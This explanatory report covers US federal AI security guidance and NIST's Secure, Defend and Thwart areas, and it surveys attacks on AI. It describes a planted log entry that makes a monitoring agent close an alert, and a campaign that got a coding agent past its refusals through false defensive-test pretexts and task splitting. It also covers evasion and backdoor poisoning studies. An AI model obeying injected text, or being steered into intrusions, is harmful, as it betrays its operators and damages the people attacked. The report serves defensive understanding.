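# Securing AI Systems: How US Federal AI Security Frameworks Define and Manage the Risk

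## What is being secured, and which agencies write the guidance

AI security is the protection of AI systems against people trying to steal from them, tamper with them or stop them working. In the United States, several federal bodies write guidance on it, most of it voluntary. On 3 February 2026, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told an industry summit in Washington that his office was drafting an "AI security policy framework". Cairncross runs the White House Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which handles cybersecurity policy for the president. ONCD is drafting the framework with the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the president's science advisers.

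Washington Technology's *White House cyber shop is crafting AI security policy framework* quoted Cairncross calling work on the framework a "hand-in-glove" effort between the two offices. The framework is meant to build security into American AI "tech stacks", the layers of hardware, models and software that make up a working product, without security becoming a "friction point" for innovation. Cairncross gave no completion date, though he had been mentioning the framework in public since late 2025, according to Mondaq's *NY Enacts RAISE Act Amid Federal AI Security Push*. Neither article reports him saying whom the framework would bind, which attacks it would address, or whether it would add requirements or gather existing guidance. The national cyber strategy that his office was writing at the same time, released on 6 March 2026, is a separate document about cybersecurity as a whole.

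### The parts of an AI system

A company that sells kitchen appliances online might put an AI assistant on its website to deal with customers. The assistant is built around a language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. The model learns to do this from training data. Most of that data is a vast body of text collected by the model's developer, and the rest is a few thousand of the appliance company's own support conversations, which the company uses to adapt the model to its products. What the model learns is stored in its weights, billions of numbers that determine how it responds to any input, so anyone who copies the weights has the model.

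When a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, software around the model assembles a prompt containing the company's standing instructions (be polite, never refund more than $100 without human approval), the customer's message and perhaps a page of the returns policy. The model reads all of it as one run of text. Its tools are the connections through which its output has effects. One looks up orders, another issues refunds and another sends email. The assistant counts as an AI agent because it can act through these tools in pursuit of a goal. The serving infrastructure consists of the servers, network connections, accounts and logs that keep the system running.

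A company that uses an AI system may own very little of it. It typically rents the model from a developer and the servers from a cloud provider, so each of the three firms holds some of the parts and none can secure the whole system alone. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also divides AI systems into parts. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, a NIST project to adapt existing federal safeguards to AI, treats training and test data, model weights and configuration settings as distinct components that need protection.

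Federal law defines information security by three properties, and NIST uses the same three for AI. The first is confidentiality, which means keeping information from people who aren't authorized to see it. Confidentiality is lost if a stranger gets the assistant to reveal another customer's address, or if a thief copies the model's weights, which may be the most valuable file the developer owns.

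Integrity means that nobody improperly changes or destroys information. An attacker could add doctored conversations to the company's support records so that the assistant learns to approve any refund request containing a certain phrase. Security researchers call this data poisoning. In ordinary software, an engineer can usually detect a change by comparing the program with a clean copy. The same check can miss an attack on the assistant. In a prompt injection, for example, a sentence hidden in a customer's email could make the assistant refund the wrong account without changing its weights, so they would still match the clean copy.

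The third property, availability, means that authorized users can reach a system promptly and reliably. An attacker who floods the assistant with very long requests can shut out real customers. If the company pays for the model by the word, the attacker can also use up a month's budget in a morning.

All of these examples involve someone who intends harm. An assistant that invents a returns policy without being manipulated has made a possibly expensive mistake, but it hasn't been attacked. Securing the assistant also differs from using AI to secure the company's network, although federal documents often cover both together.

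### What a framework is

Cairncross chose the word "framework", which commits the government to little. A framework is a structured set of outcomes, controls or practices for managing a risk, and it binds nobody until a law, order or contract makes it binding. It is easily confused with several related terms.

A control is a specific safeguard that an organisation can put in place and an assessor can check. For example, the rule "The assistant may read only the orders of the customer who is logged in" is a control that applies the principle of least privilege, under which a person or program gets no more access than the task needs. A standard is a specification exact enough to test against. The Advanced Encryption Standard, for instance, fixes each step of scrambling data, so the company's software can be tested for whether it follows them.

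A rule, or regulation, is a requirement that an agency issues under powers from Congress and can enforce. If the appliance company were a health insurer, the HIPAA Security Rule would require it to protect the medical records its assistant can access. A law comes from the legislature itself. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 requires federal agencies to protect their systems. It would cover the assistant if the Social Security Administration ran it, but it does not apply to the appliance company.

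An "AI security policy framework" could fall almost anywhere among these. The word "policy" suggests a statement of aims and responsibilities more than a set of technical requirements. So does Cairncross's comment to telecoms executives in March that the administration was "not looking to push a compliance checklist on industry", which Broadband Breakfast reported in *Trump's Cyber Strategy Prioritizes Protection Against 'Foreign Adversaries'* (2026). Agencies could still turn such a document into contract terms later.

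Whatever ONCD produces will join three NIST documents on which much of the existing guidance rests:

- **The Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0**, from 2024, is a list of outcomes that an organisation of any kind should achieve, in six groups: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. One outcome is that the organisation sets, enforces and reviews access permissions. How to get there is up to the organisation.
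- **Special Publication (SP) 800-53** is a catalogue of more than a thousand security and privacy controls and refinements of them. Federal agencies must choose from it to protect their systems. A private company may do so by choice, or because a government contract demands it.
- **The AI Risk Management Framework**, from 2023, deals with AI in particular, but with much more than security: it also covers safety, privacy, bias and reliability. NIST organises it into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), and its use is voluntary.

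The CSF gives the appliance company the goal of limiting what its assistant can access, and SP 800-53 provides the least-privilege control for meeting that goal. Using the AI Risk Management Framework, the company would first ask whether an assistant that sometimes makes mistakes should issue refunds at all.

### Who writes what

ONCD and OSTP, both part of the Executive Office of the President, set direction and coordinate but leave the technical writing to others. Congress created ONCD in 2021. Michael Kratsios currently directs OSTP, which dates from 1976. According to Mondaq, the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also proposed a centre for sharing information about AI threats among operators of critical infrastructure, with ONCD and NIST's AI centre both involved.

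NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, writes standards and guidelines but cannot penalize anyone for ignoring them. In a March 2026 briefing, it described its AI work as divided between two units (NIST, 2026). One is the Information Technology Laboratory, which maintains the CSF and SP 800-53. The other was then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a smaller body that deals directly with the companies building the most capable models.

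That centre has had three names in under three years. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025. FedScoop, in *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, judged that its main role stayed more or less the same. Since the autumn of 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its duties, as listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* page, include:

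- helping to write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems;
- making voluntary testing agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking or at making chemical weapons;
- examining foreign AI systems for vulnerabilities, including backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger sets off.

The agreements give the centre access that a standards body would not normally have. Under those it announced in 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, it tests models before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Under its third duty, the centre has already published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

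The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies and operators of infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals defend their networks. Unlike NIST, it can issue Binding Operational Directives. These are mandatory for federal civilian agencies, as the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) explains in a guide to the presidential order of June 2026 on AI security, but they do not bind private companies.

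The National Security Agency (NSA) is an intelligence agency that also helps protect "national security systems", the government networks that carry classified or military information. It has its own AI security centre. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the June order directs the NSA, CISA and the Treasury to develop a secret benchmark, which the NSA will use to decide which new models count as "frontier" models, the most capable class.

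Formally, NIST writes guidance for everyone, CISA directs civilian agencies and the NSA looks after classified systems, but they increasingly write guidance together. On 16 October 2026, CAISSI, CISA and the NSA's centre jointly published ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents break out of their limits during training or testing. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* sets out how the reporting advice still follows the old boundaries. Developers report a cybersecurity incident to CISA where the law requires it, and can choose to send details of the agent's own behaviour in the same incident to CAISSI and the NSA.

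CISA's role is less certain than its legal powers suggest. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, found the agency "nowhere to be seen" in the government's newest AI security project that October. The omission is odd because CISA is the body that can order civilian agencies to fix security problems.

### From "Artificial Intelligence" to "Super Intelligence"

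Recent publications from these agencies use unfamiliar names because of Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. Executive agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. They need not change regulations, contracts or other documents that they had already issued. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the full text. Trump objected that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

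The order defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever "artificial intelligence" already meant in federal law (15 U.S.C. § 9401(3)), which is roughly a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that humans have set. The definition includes none of the opening section's claims about how far today's systems have come, so it covers even a spam filter. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system that far exceeds human ability, and a reader who assumes that meaning in a NIST document will badly misread it.

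The order has had little legal effect so far. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), noted that it changes no statute, places no duty on private parties and carries no penalty. Trump gave Kratsios, who is also his science assistant, 60 days to propose a new statutory definition, making it due on 28 November 2026. The order does not require anyone to publish the proposal, and only Congress can enact it. If Congress did, the change would also affect contract requirements, grant programmes and agency guidance, which borrow the current definition, as Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* points out.

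NIST and the NSA changed the names of several bodies and projects within weeks.

| Earlier name | Name since autumn 2026 | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | NIST's centre for testing models and working with their developers |
| AI Security Center | Super Intelligence Security Center | The NSA's centre for AI security |
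| NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium | NIST SI Consortium | Companies, universities and others that advise NIST on measurement |
| Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) | Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) | The project adapting SP 800-53 to AI |

This was the consortium's second new name in a year. NIST had dropped "Safety" from the consortium's title only that spring, as FedScoop reported in *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. The White House has also used the term in naming a new body, the Super Intelligence Force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton leads. The force has 120 days to recommend a federal response to advancing AI, and its remit includes cybersecurity, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

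Older publications keep their titles, so both vocabularies are now in use. NIST's main web page on the subject, which dates from 2017, is headed *Super intelligence*, but the first framework it lists is still the AI Risk Management Framework. The COSIS project offers a downloadable draft called *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*.

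## Securing AI, defending with AI and resisting AI-enabled attacks

The appliance company with the refund assistant faces three AI security risks. Someone might trick the assistant into paying out refunds. If the company buys AI software to watch its network for intruders, the software might miss one. A criminal might also use AI to imitate the finance director's voice and ask a clerk for a bank transfer, which could happen even if the company had never used AI.

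*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary NIST draft that applies the CSF to AI, calls these concerns Secure, Defend and Thwart. Secure is AI security in the strict sense, which means protecting AI systems and the data, suppliers and other systems they depend on. Defend is AI-enabled cyber defence, such as using a model to sort through thousands of alerts and find the few that matter. Thwart means withstanding AI-enabled attacks, in which the adversary uses AI as a tool, whatever the target.

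| | Secure | Defend | Thwart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part AI plays | The thing protected | The defender's tool | The attacker's tool |
| Example | Stopping a hidden sentence in an email from steering the refund assistant | Software that flags a login from an unusual place | Training clerks to call back before acting on a voice they recognise |
| Who is responsible | Whoever the organisation holds accountable for what its autonomous systems do | Leaders who approve and oversee automated actions, such as blocking a user | Staff whose job is to strengthen the organisation's defences |
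| Success | Nobody steals from the system, tampers with it or stops it working | The tool catches real attacks and raises few false alarms | The organisation can detect, withstand and recover from attacks that come faster and in greater numbers |

Responsibility is less clear in practice than these assignments suggest. The draft calls for a human to answer for the actions of every AI system, but each organisation has to decide who. According to slides from NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026), participants in NIST's working sessions on Secure described a tension between the rush to adopt AI and unclear ownership of the risk. At the appliance company, customer service probably chose the assistant, the security team would choose the network monitor, and the clerk who takes the fake call works in finance.

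For Defend, Megas and colleagues suggest judging a tool by its precision, its recall and how often people override it. If the company's monitor raises 100 alarms in a year and 80 are real attacks, its precision is 80%. If the company suffered 160 attacks that year, the monitor caught half of them, so its recall is 50%. In its guidance on evaluating performance, the draft offers no AI-specific measure for Secure or Thwart and refers organisations to standard cybersecurity practice. Success in those areas is partly the absence of successful attacks, and a year without any may only mean that nobody tried.

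### The argument for keeping them apart

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The assets differ. Secure protects AI systems. Defend and Thwart protect anything the organisation has, whether or not AI is involved.
2. The failures differ. An AI system that leaks its training data, a defensive tool that invents an intrusion and a clerk who believes a cloned voice have little in common.
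3. The evidence differs. Someone investigating one of these failures would have to look in a different place from someone investigating another.
4. An organisation can therefore do well in one area and badly in another, and a single verdict on its "AI security" would hide the difference.

The premise about assets is the weakest. It separates Secure from the other two areas but not Defend from Thwart, which differ in who is using the AI. It also makes it hard to decide how many focus areas there should be. NIST's *Reflections from the First Cyber AI Profile Workshop* reports that participants at the April 2025 workshop wanted another focus area for sensitive data and its use in AI systems. Data is a distinct asset, but so are model weights, and a focus area for every component would be impractical.

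The premise about failures is better supported. For its January 2026 workshop, NIST listed typical problems for each area. The Secure problems included poisoned data, leaks of private training data and the difficulty of handling systems whose behaviour varies. The Defend problems included tools that produce confident but false statements or cannot show the reasoning behind an alert. The Thwart problems covered what attackers can now do more easily, including faked voices, faster discovery of software flaws and malware that adapts. Many of the Defend problems can occur without an attacker, so a monitoring tool can fail badly even when nobody is interfering with it.

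The three areas differ most clearly in the evidence available. The company can test its own assistant by sending it hostile messages, and it can check its monitor's alerts against what investigators later confirm. AI-enabled attacks are harder to recognise, because the target sees a convincing email or a burst of login attempts but usually can't see what produced them. Megas and colleagues expect many such attacks to go undetected until defenders understand better how adversaries use AI. Sometimes only the company that runs the attacker's model can tell that AI was used.

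Attacks on AI and attacks that use AI need different remedies. Participants at the first workshop asked for response plans that distinguish attacks on AI models from ordinary security incidents. If someone has poisoned a model, the organisation may need to restore the last version it knows to be good, which would not help against a fraudulent phone call. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* (2026) reports that NIST is also considering what records investigators will need, including a model's history and where its components came from.

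An organization can do well in one of these areas and remain exposed in another. An appliance company could own an excellent network monitor and still run an assistant that refunds anyone who words the request cleverly. A hardware shop with no AI has nothing to secure in NIST's sense, but it could still lose a month's takings to a scammer using a cloned voice. Megas and colleagues therefore rate the urgency of each CSF outcome separately for the three areas, from 1 for the most urgent to 3. Setting out who is responsible for cybersecurity risk gets a 1 for Defend, a 2 for Thwart and a 3 for Secure. Building security into hiring and staff management gets a 1 for Secure and Thwart but a 3 for Defend. NIST describes the ratings as subjective, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but a single rating per outcome would have hidden these differences.

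### NIST's argument for treating them together

NIST rates each Focus Area separately but holds that "each Focus Area enables the other two". Megas and colleagues explain some of the links. AI-enabled defences are better at finding threats to an organisation's AI systems if those systems are already well secured. The basic practices behind Secure also make an organisation more resilient to AI-enabled attacks, and learning how adversaries use AI helps it decide what to strengthen next.

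This is consistent with the argument for separation, because a company that protects its AI systems well has a better chance of resisting AI-enabled attacks but may still be fooled by a cloned voice. The disagreement is about how to organise the work, and NIST has practical reasons for treating the three areas together. Security chiefs told the agency that they were already busy with daily operations and needed help deciding what to do first, which three unrelated sets of guidance would be unlikely to provide. Participants at the January workshop told NIST that AI agents may also need special treatment in all three areas. Barbara Cuthill, who co-wrote the draft, said in NIST's announcement that every organisation would eventually have to deal with all three.

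Another reason the areas cannot be fully independent is that a defensive tool that uses AI is itself an AI system, so any such tool a company buys under Defend adds to what it must protect under Secure. Work under Secure doesn't have to involve Defend, since a company can secure its refund assistant without using AI.

The draft has trouble with this overlap. Under one CSF outcome, organisations decide in advance how they might respond to different risks, for example by reducing or avoiding them. For that outcome, the draft lists prompt injection, data poisoning and model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model's answers) under Defend, but under Secure it has only the stock phrase that standard cybersecurity practices apply. That is odd, since all three are attacks on AI systems of any kind. If the appliance company consulted only the Secure material for its refund assistant,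 it would miss the advice.

NIST asked reviewers how useful it was to show the three areas side by side and how valuable it would be to present each separately. The workshop and public comment period drew more than 1,400 comments on the draft as a whole. Some workshop participants suggested a workbook that readers could filter, which would give a bank and a model developer different views of the same material. NIST (2026) scheduled an online session on delivery formats for 12 May. A filter would be sensible if NIST first moves the misplaced advice. Splitting the preliminary draft into three documents as it stands would leave gaps in at least one of them.

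### Cases that fall under two areas

Secure, Defend and Thwart describe the part AI plays in an incident, and AI can play more than one part. For each incident, it helps to ask whether somebody interfered with an AI system and who, if anyone, was using AI as a tool.

Suppose an AI agent monitors a web server's logs for signs of attack. The logs include the name that each visitor's browser gives for itself, which the visitor can change to any text. An attacker replaces the name with a claim that the traffic is an authorised test and that any AI reading the log should close the alert. The agent treats this text as an instruction and closes the alert.

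This is a prompt injection against an AI system, so it falls under Secure. It also falls under Defend, because the system's job was defence and it missed an attack. It doesn't fall under Thwart unless the attacker used AI to carry out the attack. Both labels are useful because the company has to limit what text in a log can cause the agent to do and recheck the alerts that the agent closed.

Megas and colleagues recommend human checks for defensive AI, along with confidence thresholds that indicate when an output is reliable enough to act on. A threshold would be a poor safeguard when an agent has accepted a false explanation, since the agent may report high confidence in it. Alexandra Seymour, a policy official at ONCD, raised the general problem in February 2026. According to CyberScoop, she said that organisations using AI to defend themselves should not end up "widening the attack surface"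 (the points at which an attacker can try to get in).

The best-known real case began in mid-September 2025, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, detected an espionage campaign running on its own product. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had built an attack framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and used it against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

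The attackers had to get around Claude's training, which is meant to make it refuse such work. They told Claude they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were running defensive tests. Their framework also split each intrusion into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, that looked harmless one at a time. In one example from Anthropic, Claude spent one to four hours mapping a target, finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and, once a person had approved, breaking in, while the person spent two to ten minutes on their part.

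Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace, volume and pattern of the requests, which peaked at several per second. But people chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to attack and made the final decisions about what to steal. They also had to check Claude's results, which sometimes included passwords that didn't work or public information presented as a discovery.

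For the 30 targets, this was a Thwart problem, whether or not they had AI systems of their own. The attackers relied mostly on ordinary, freely available hacking tools. For Anthropic the classification is harder. The attackers deceived Claude into doing what Anthropic had trained it to refuse, but they didn't steal or alter its weights or knock the service offline. The deception counts as a breach of integrity, and so as a Secure problem, only if a developer's limits on how people may use a model are part of the system that needs protecting. Anthropic acted as though they were, banning the accounts and improving the classifiers it uses to spot misuse. Its investigators also used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the case, which is Defend.

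Banning accounts worked because the attackers were using Claude through Anthropic's own service. If a thief instead copied a model's weights from its developer and used the copy six months later to break into a hospital, the theft would be a Secure failure at the developer. The break-in would be a Thwart problem for the hospital, which had no part in the theft and could not have prevented it. The two events have different victims and need different defences, so it would be a mistake to treat them as a single "AI security" problem. They are still linked, because the theft removes one of the best ways to resist attacks that use the model. The thief runs the copy on private machines, where the developer cannot ban accounts or monitor requests. The hospital would face the same danger if the developer had published the weights openly, although there would then be no Secure failure.

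The last case is a model that finds flaws in the software serving another model, meaning the program that loads the weights and passes requests to them. This is realistic, since MeriTalk's *Cairncross* (2026) noted that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in spring 2026, can find and exploit vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. The case falls under Secure whoever finds the flaw, because the flaw puts an AI system at risk and might let an attacker read other customers' conversations. The second label depends on who runs the first model, even if the commands are identical. If the developer's own engineers run it and fix what it finds, they are using AI for defence, so the case also belongs to Defend. If an intruder runs it, the case also belongs to Thwart.

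If the person who finds a flaw in an AI system doesn't use AI, only Secure applies. NIST's AI centre has reported security vulnerabilities to three leading American AI companies, and built working attacks to test how hard the flaws would be to exploit. One chain of flaws could have compromised the agent mode of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. According to NIST, the companies fixed all the flaws. That work counts as securing AI whichever tools the testers used.

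### How public statements slide between them

AI specialists and security specialists don't yet share a vocabulary for these distinctions. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2026) lists the need for a consistent taxonomy among the main themes of the January discussions.

In its story on the ONCD framework, Washington Technology explained that an AI security blueprint helps organisations manage risks to how their AI systems function, and correctly gave data poisoning as an example. It then turned to agents that can automate break-ins and to the campaign against some 30 organisations that Anthropic had reported. Data poisoning is a Secure problem, while automated break-ins are mostly a Thwart problem, but a reader of the story could easily conclude that the framework would deal with both. Building security into American AI products might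 make a model like Claude harder to misuse, but it would not repair the networks of the organisations under attack.

Mondaq's summary of the same announcement similarly connects a framework for protecting AI technology stacks to the proposed centre for sharing threat information and to Cairncross's earlier remarks about AI's growing role in cyber threats. In a discussion recorded on 29 September 2026, Cairncross talked about finding ways to deploy advanced AI quickly and securely. He also said that AI models were "dragging to the surface" security problems that had gone unaddressed for decades, such as outdated systems and devices that their makers no longer support. He wanted more money and effort put into basic security, because the newest technology was "not necessarily" the only fix. His advice on basic security is sound for resisting AI-enabled attacks but has almost nothing to do with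 securing AI.

A discussion of Thwart can also shift into Defend. The *Readout of the White House Convening on Artificial Intelligence for Cyber Defense* begins with adversaries who use AI to scale up their attacks, then describes how the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees the management of federal agencies, is helping those agencies adopt AI-powered security tools. Such tools may often be the right response, since people cannot keep up by hand with an attack that sends several requests a second, but the case has to be made for each kind of attack. A faster alert system won't help a clerk who is talking to a cloned voice, and Cairncross's outdated devices need replacing whether or not AI monitors them. AI tools also bring the risk of the planted log entry.

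Similar titles can mislead. The title of *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, uses almost the same words as ONCD. But the article starts from a run of news stories about AI breaching the security of websites. Someone searching for the White House's plans could find it and misunderstand what those plans are for.

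The three areas are easy to distinguish. Utility Dive, reporting on NIST's draft, wrote that organisations need to manage the security of their AI systems, improve their defences with AI and block attacks that use it. Seymour also treated the three separately in her February speech, where she spoke of promoting AI-enabled defensive tools, concerns about the security of AI and countering its abuse by adversaries. Her office should easily be able to state which of the three its own framework will cover.

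## How attacks change what an AI system does

An attacker can make the appliance company's refund assistant misbehave without finding a mistake in anyone's code. Breaking into ordinary software usually takes a flaw in the code, such as a login page that accepts a blank password, which a programmer can fix once it is known. The software around an AI model has such flaws too, but NIST set them aside when it asked for public advice on securing AI agents in January 2026. In its notice in the Federal Register (2026), the government's official journal, it asked about "the novel risks that arise from the use of machine learning models".

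A model learns its behavior from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. During training, a program adjusts the model's weights a little at a time until the outputs fit the examples. The finished model usually works well on inputs that resemble those examples. It also produces answers for inputs that don't, and nobody has checked what those answers will be. An attacker can therefore tamper with the examples or search for an input that makes the model give a wrong result. Engineers can't fix either problem by correcting a faulty line of code.

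Language models are also vulnerable because they take instructions and data through the same channel. The refund assistant receives its whole prompt, including the customer's email, as one sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. Developers label the parts and train the model to put the company's instructions first. That training makes the right behaviour more likely, but the model may still carry out a sentence in the email if it looks enough like an instruction.

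### NIST's classification

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of the field, numbered AI 100-2e2025, sorts attacks by the type of AI, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. It separates predictive AI, such as a spam filter, from generative AI, such as a chatbot. NIST published the original guidelines in January 2024. According to NIST, the March 2025 edition restructured the material on generative AI and added an index of attacks.

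Attackers' goals mostly follow the three security properties. An attacker may want to break a system's availability, integrity or privacy. Privacy is the field's usual word for confidentiality, and it covers secrets about the model as well as personal data. For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues add misuse, in which the attacker gets around limits that the developer placed on the model. Attackers' knowledge ranges from "white-box", where they know everything about the model, to "black-box", where they can only send inputs and look at the answers. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but defenders test against it because it is the worst case.

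| Attack | Stage | What the attacker needs | Usual goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | After deployment | A way to submit altered inputs | Integrity: a wrong answer, often one the attacker chose |
| Poisoning | Training | Control of some training data, or of the weights or training code | Integrity or availability |
| Privacy attacks and model extraction | After deployment | The ability to query the model | Privacy: facts about the training data or the model |
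| Prompt injection | After deployment | A way to get text in front of the model, directly or through something it reads | Any of the four, including misuse |

The guide belongs under Secure, although Nextgov's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks* (2025) introduced it as a guide to combating "artificial intelligence-powered cyberattacks", which would put it under Thwart. The article also reported a warning from the guide's lead author, NIST's Apostol Vassilev, that all models are vulnerable at every stage of development, deployment and use.

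### Evasion

Suppose the appliance company asks customers for a photo of the broken kettle and uses an image model to judge the damage. A fraudster photographs an intact kettle and changes the pixels too slightly for a person to notice, but the model labels the kettle broken. Altering an input to make a trained model give a wrong output is called evasion.

An attacker who has a copy of the model can find the alteration by solving an optimisation problem. If *f(x)* is the model's label for a photo *x*, and *t* is the label the attacker wants, the attacker looks for the smallest change *δ* for which *f(x + δ) = t*. Because the attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the output, a program can adjust all the pixels in the most useful direction and repeat until the model's label changes to *t*. An attacker without a copy can learn from the model's answers instead, and Vassilev and colleagues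 report that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also train a substitute model, find images that fool it and send those to the real one. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between categories.

Outside the laboratory, fraudsters have used cruder methods. ID.me, a face recognition service that several US states used to check benefit claims, counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool it in the second half of 2020. People wore masks or showed it deepfakes or pictures of someone else. Prosecutors later said that a New Jersey man had used wigs to get fake driving licences past the service in a $2.5 million fraud. Researchers who examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain found 100 that had been altered to evade it by simple means, such as cropping and blurring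 images. A company that tested its kettle model only against mathematically optimised photos would miss attacks like these.

Vassilev and colleagues identify three defences that have held up. In adversarial training, the developer adds altered examples with their correct labels to the training data. This takes a lot of computation and usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Randomised smoothing takes the most likely answer over many noisy copies of an input. It can guarantee that no change below a certain size will alter the answer, but only for some inputs, and it also reduces accuracy. Formal verification proves that an answer won't change within set limits, but it needs too much computation for large networks.

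Many other defences seemed to work until someone seriously tried to break them. Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting altered inputs, and Tramèr and colleagues later defeated 13 published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the specific defence being tested. Older, well-known attacks alone are not a serious test of a defence.

### Poisoning

A poisoning attack interferes with what the model learns. Some poisoning makes the model worse for everyone. In 2008, researchers added spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail to a spam filter's training data, and the filter then blocked more real messages. Such broad damage is fairly easy to notice because the model's accuracy falls. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers on a few chosen inputs. Backdoor poisoning changes them only when the input contains a trigger, such as a phrase or a sticker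 on a road sign, so the model can still pass every ordinary test.

Earlier studies of language models assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so on that assumption an attacker would need more poisoned documents for a larger model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The main runs used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, from 12 billion tokens for the smallest model to 260 billion for the largest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through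 the text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the data. They ran each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

The attack was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The researchers compared each model's output on 300 prompts with and without the trigger, using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is. Gibberish has high perplexity, and they counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, it succeeded at all four model sizes, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training.

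The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. One person could plausibly put 250 documents on the web. If the attack had required 0.1% of the largest model's training text, the attacker would have had to plant 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents. Souly and colleagues also cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter enough of Wikipedia to poison 0.27% of a typical training set. That is more than a thousand times the share that was enough to poison the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters.

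A model that produces gibberish after a trigger is mostly a nuisance, so the study also tested other behaviours on a smaller scale. In one test, a trigger made a model switch from English to German. Other tests poisoned fine-tuning, the later round of training that adapts a finished model, so that two models complied with harmful requests whenever a trigger followed. For one of these models, the number of poisoned examples still determined whether the attack worked when the clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. The fine-tuning result matters more to the appliance company than the main result does, because the company fine-tunes its assistant on a few thousand support conversations, some of them written by strangers.

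But Souly and colleagues did not show that anyone could poison a commercial chatbot this way. They didn't test whether a backdoor planted early in training survives the later training that turns a raw model into a well-behaved assistant. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Their largest model was small by commercial standards, and they left more complicated behaviour, such as an agent taking a harmful action on cue, to future work. The experiments do undermine the idea that a big enough training set dilutes the poison.

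That weakens the most obvious defence, searching the training data for suspicious examples, which Vassilev and colleagues note works best when the attacker has poisoned a fairly large share of the data. Developers can also try to reconstruct the trigger from the finished model, but this method generally assumes that the trigger is a fixed pattern. They can train a second model to recognise poisoned ones, but they may have to train thousands of models for it to learn from. Records of where data came from, and limits on who can change it, help more with the company's own files than with text from the open web.

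Even in theory, a defender who assumes nothing about the attack can't distinguish a backdoor from a pattern that occurs naturally in the data. If the assistant has learned to approve any refund that mentions a recall notice, the defender can't tell from its weights whether a fraudster planted that link or the company does refund recalled products.

### Privacy attacks and model extraction

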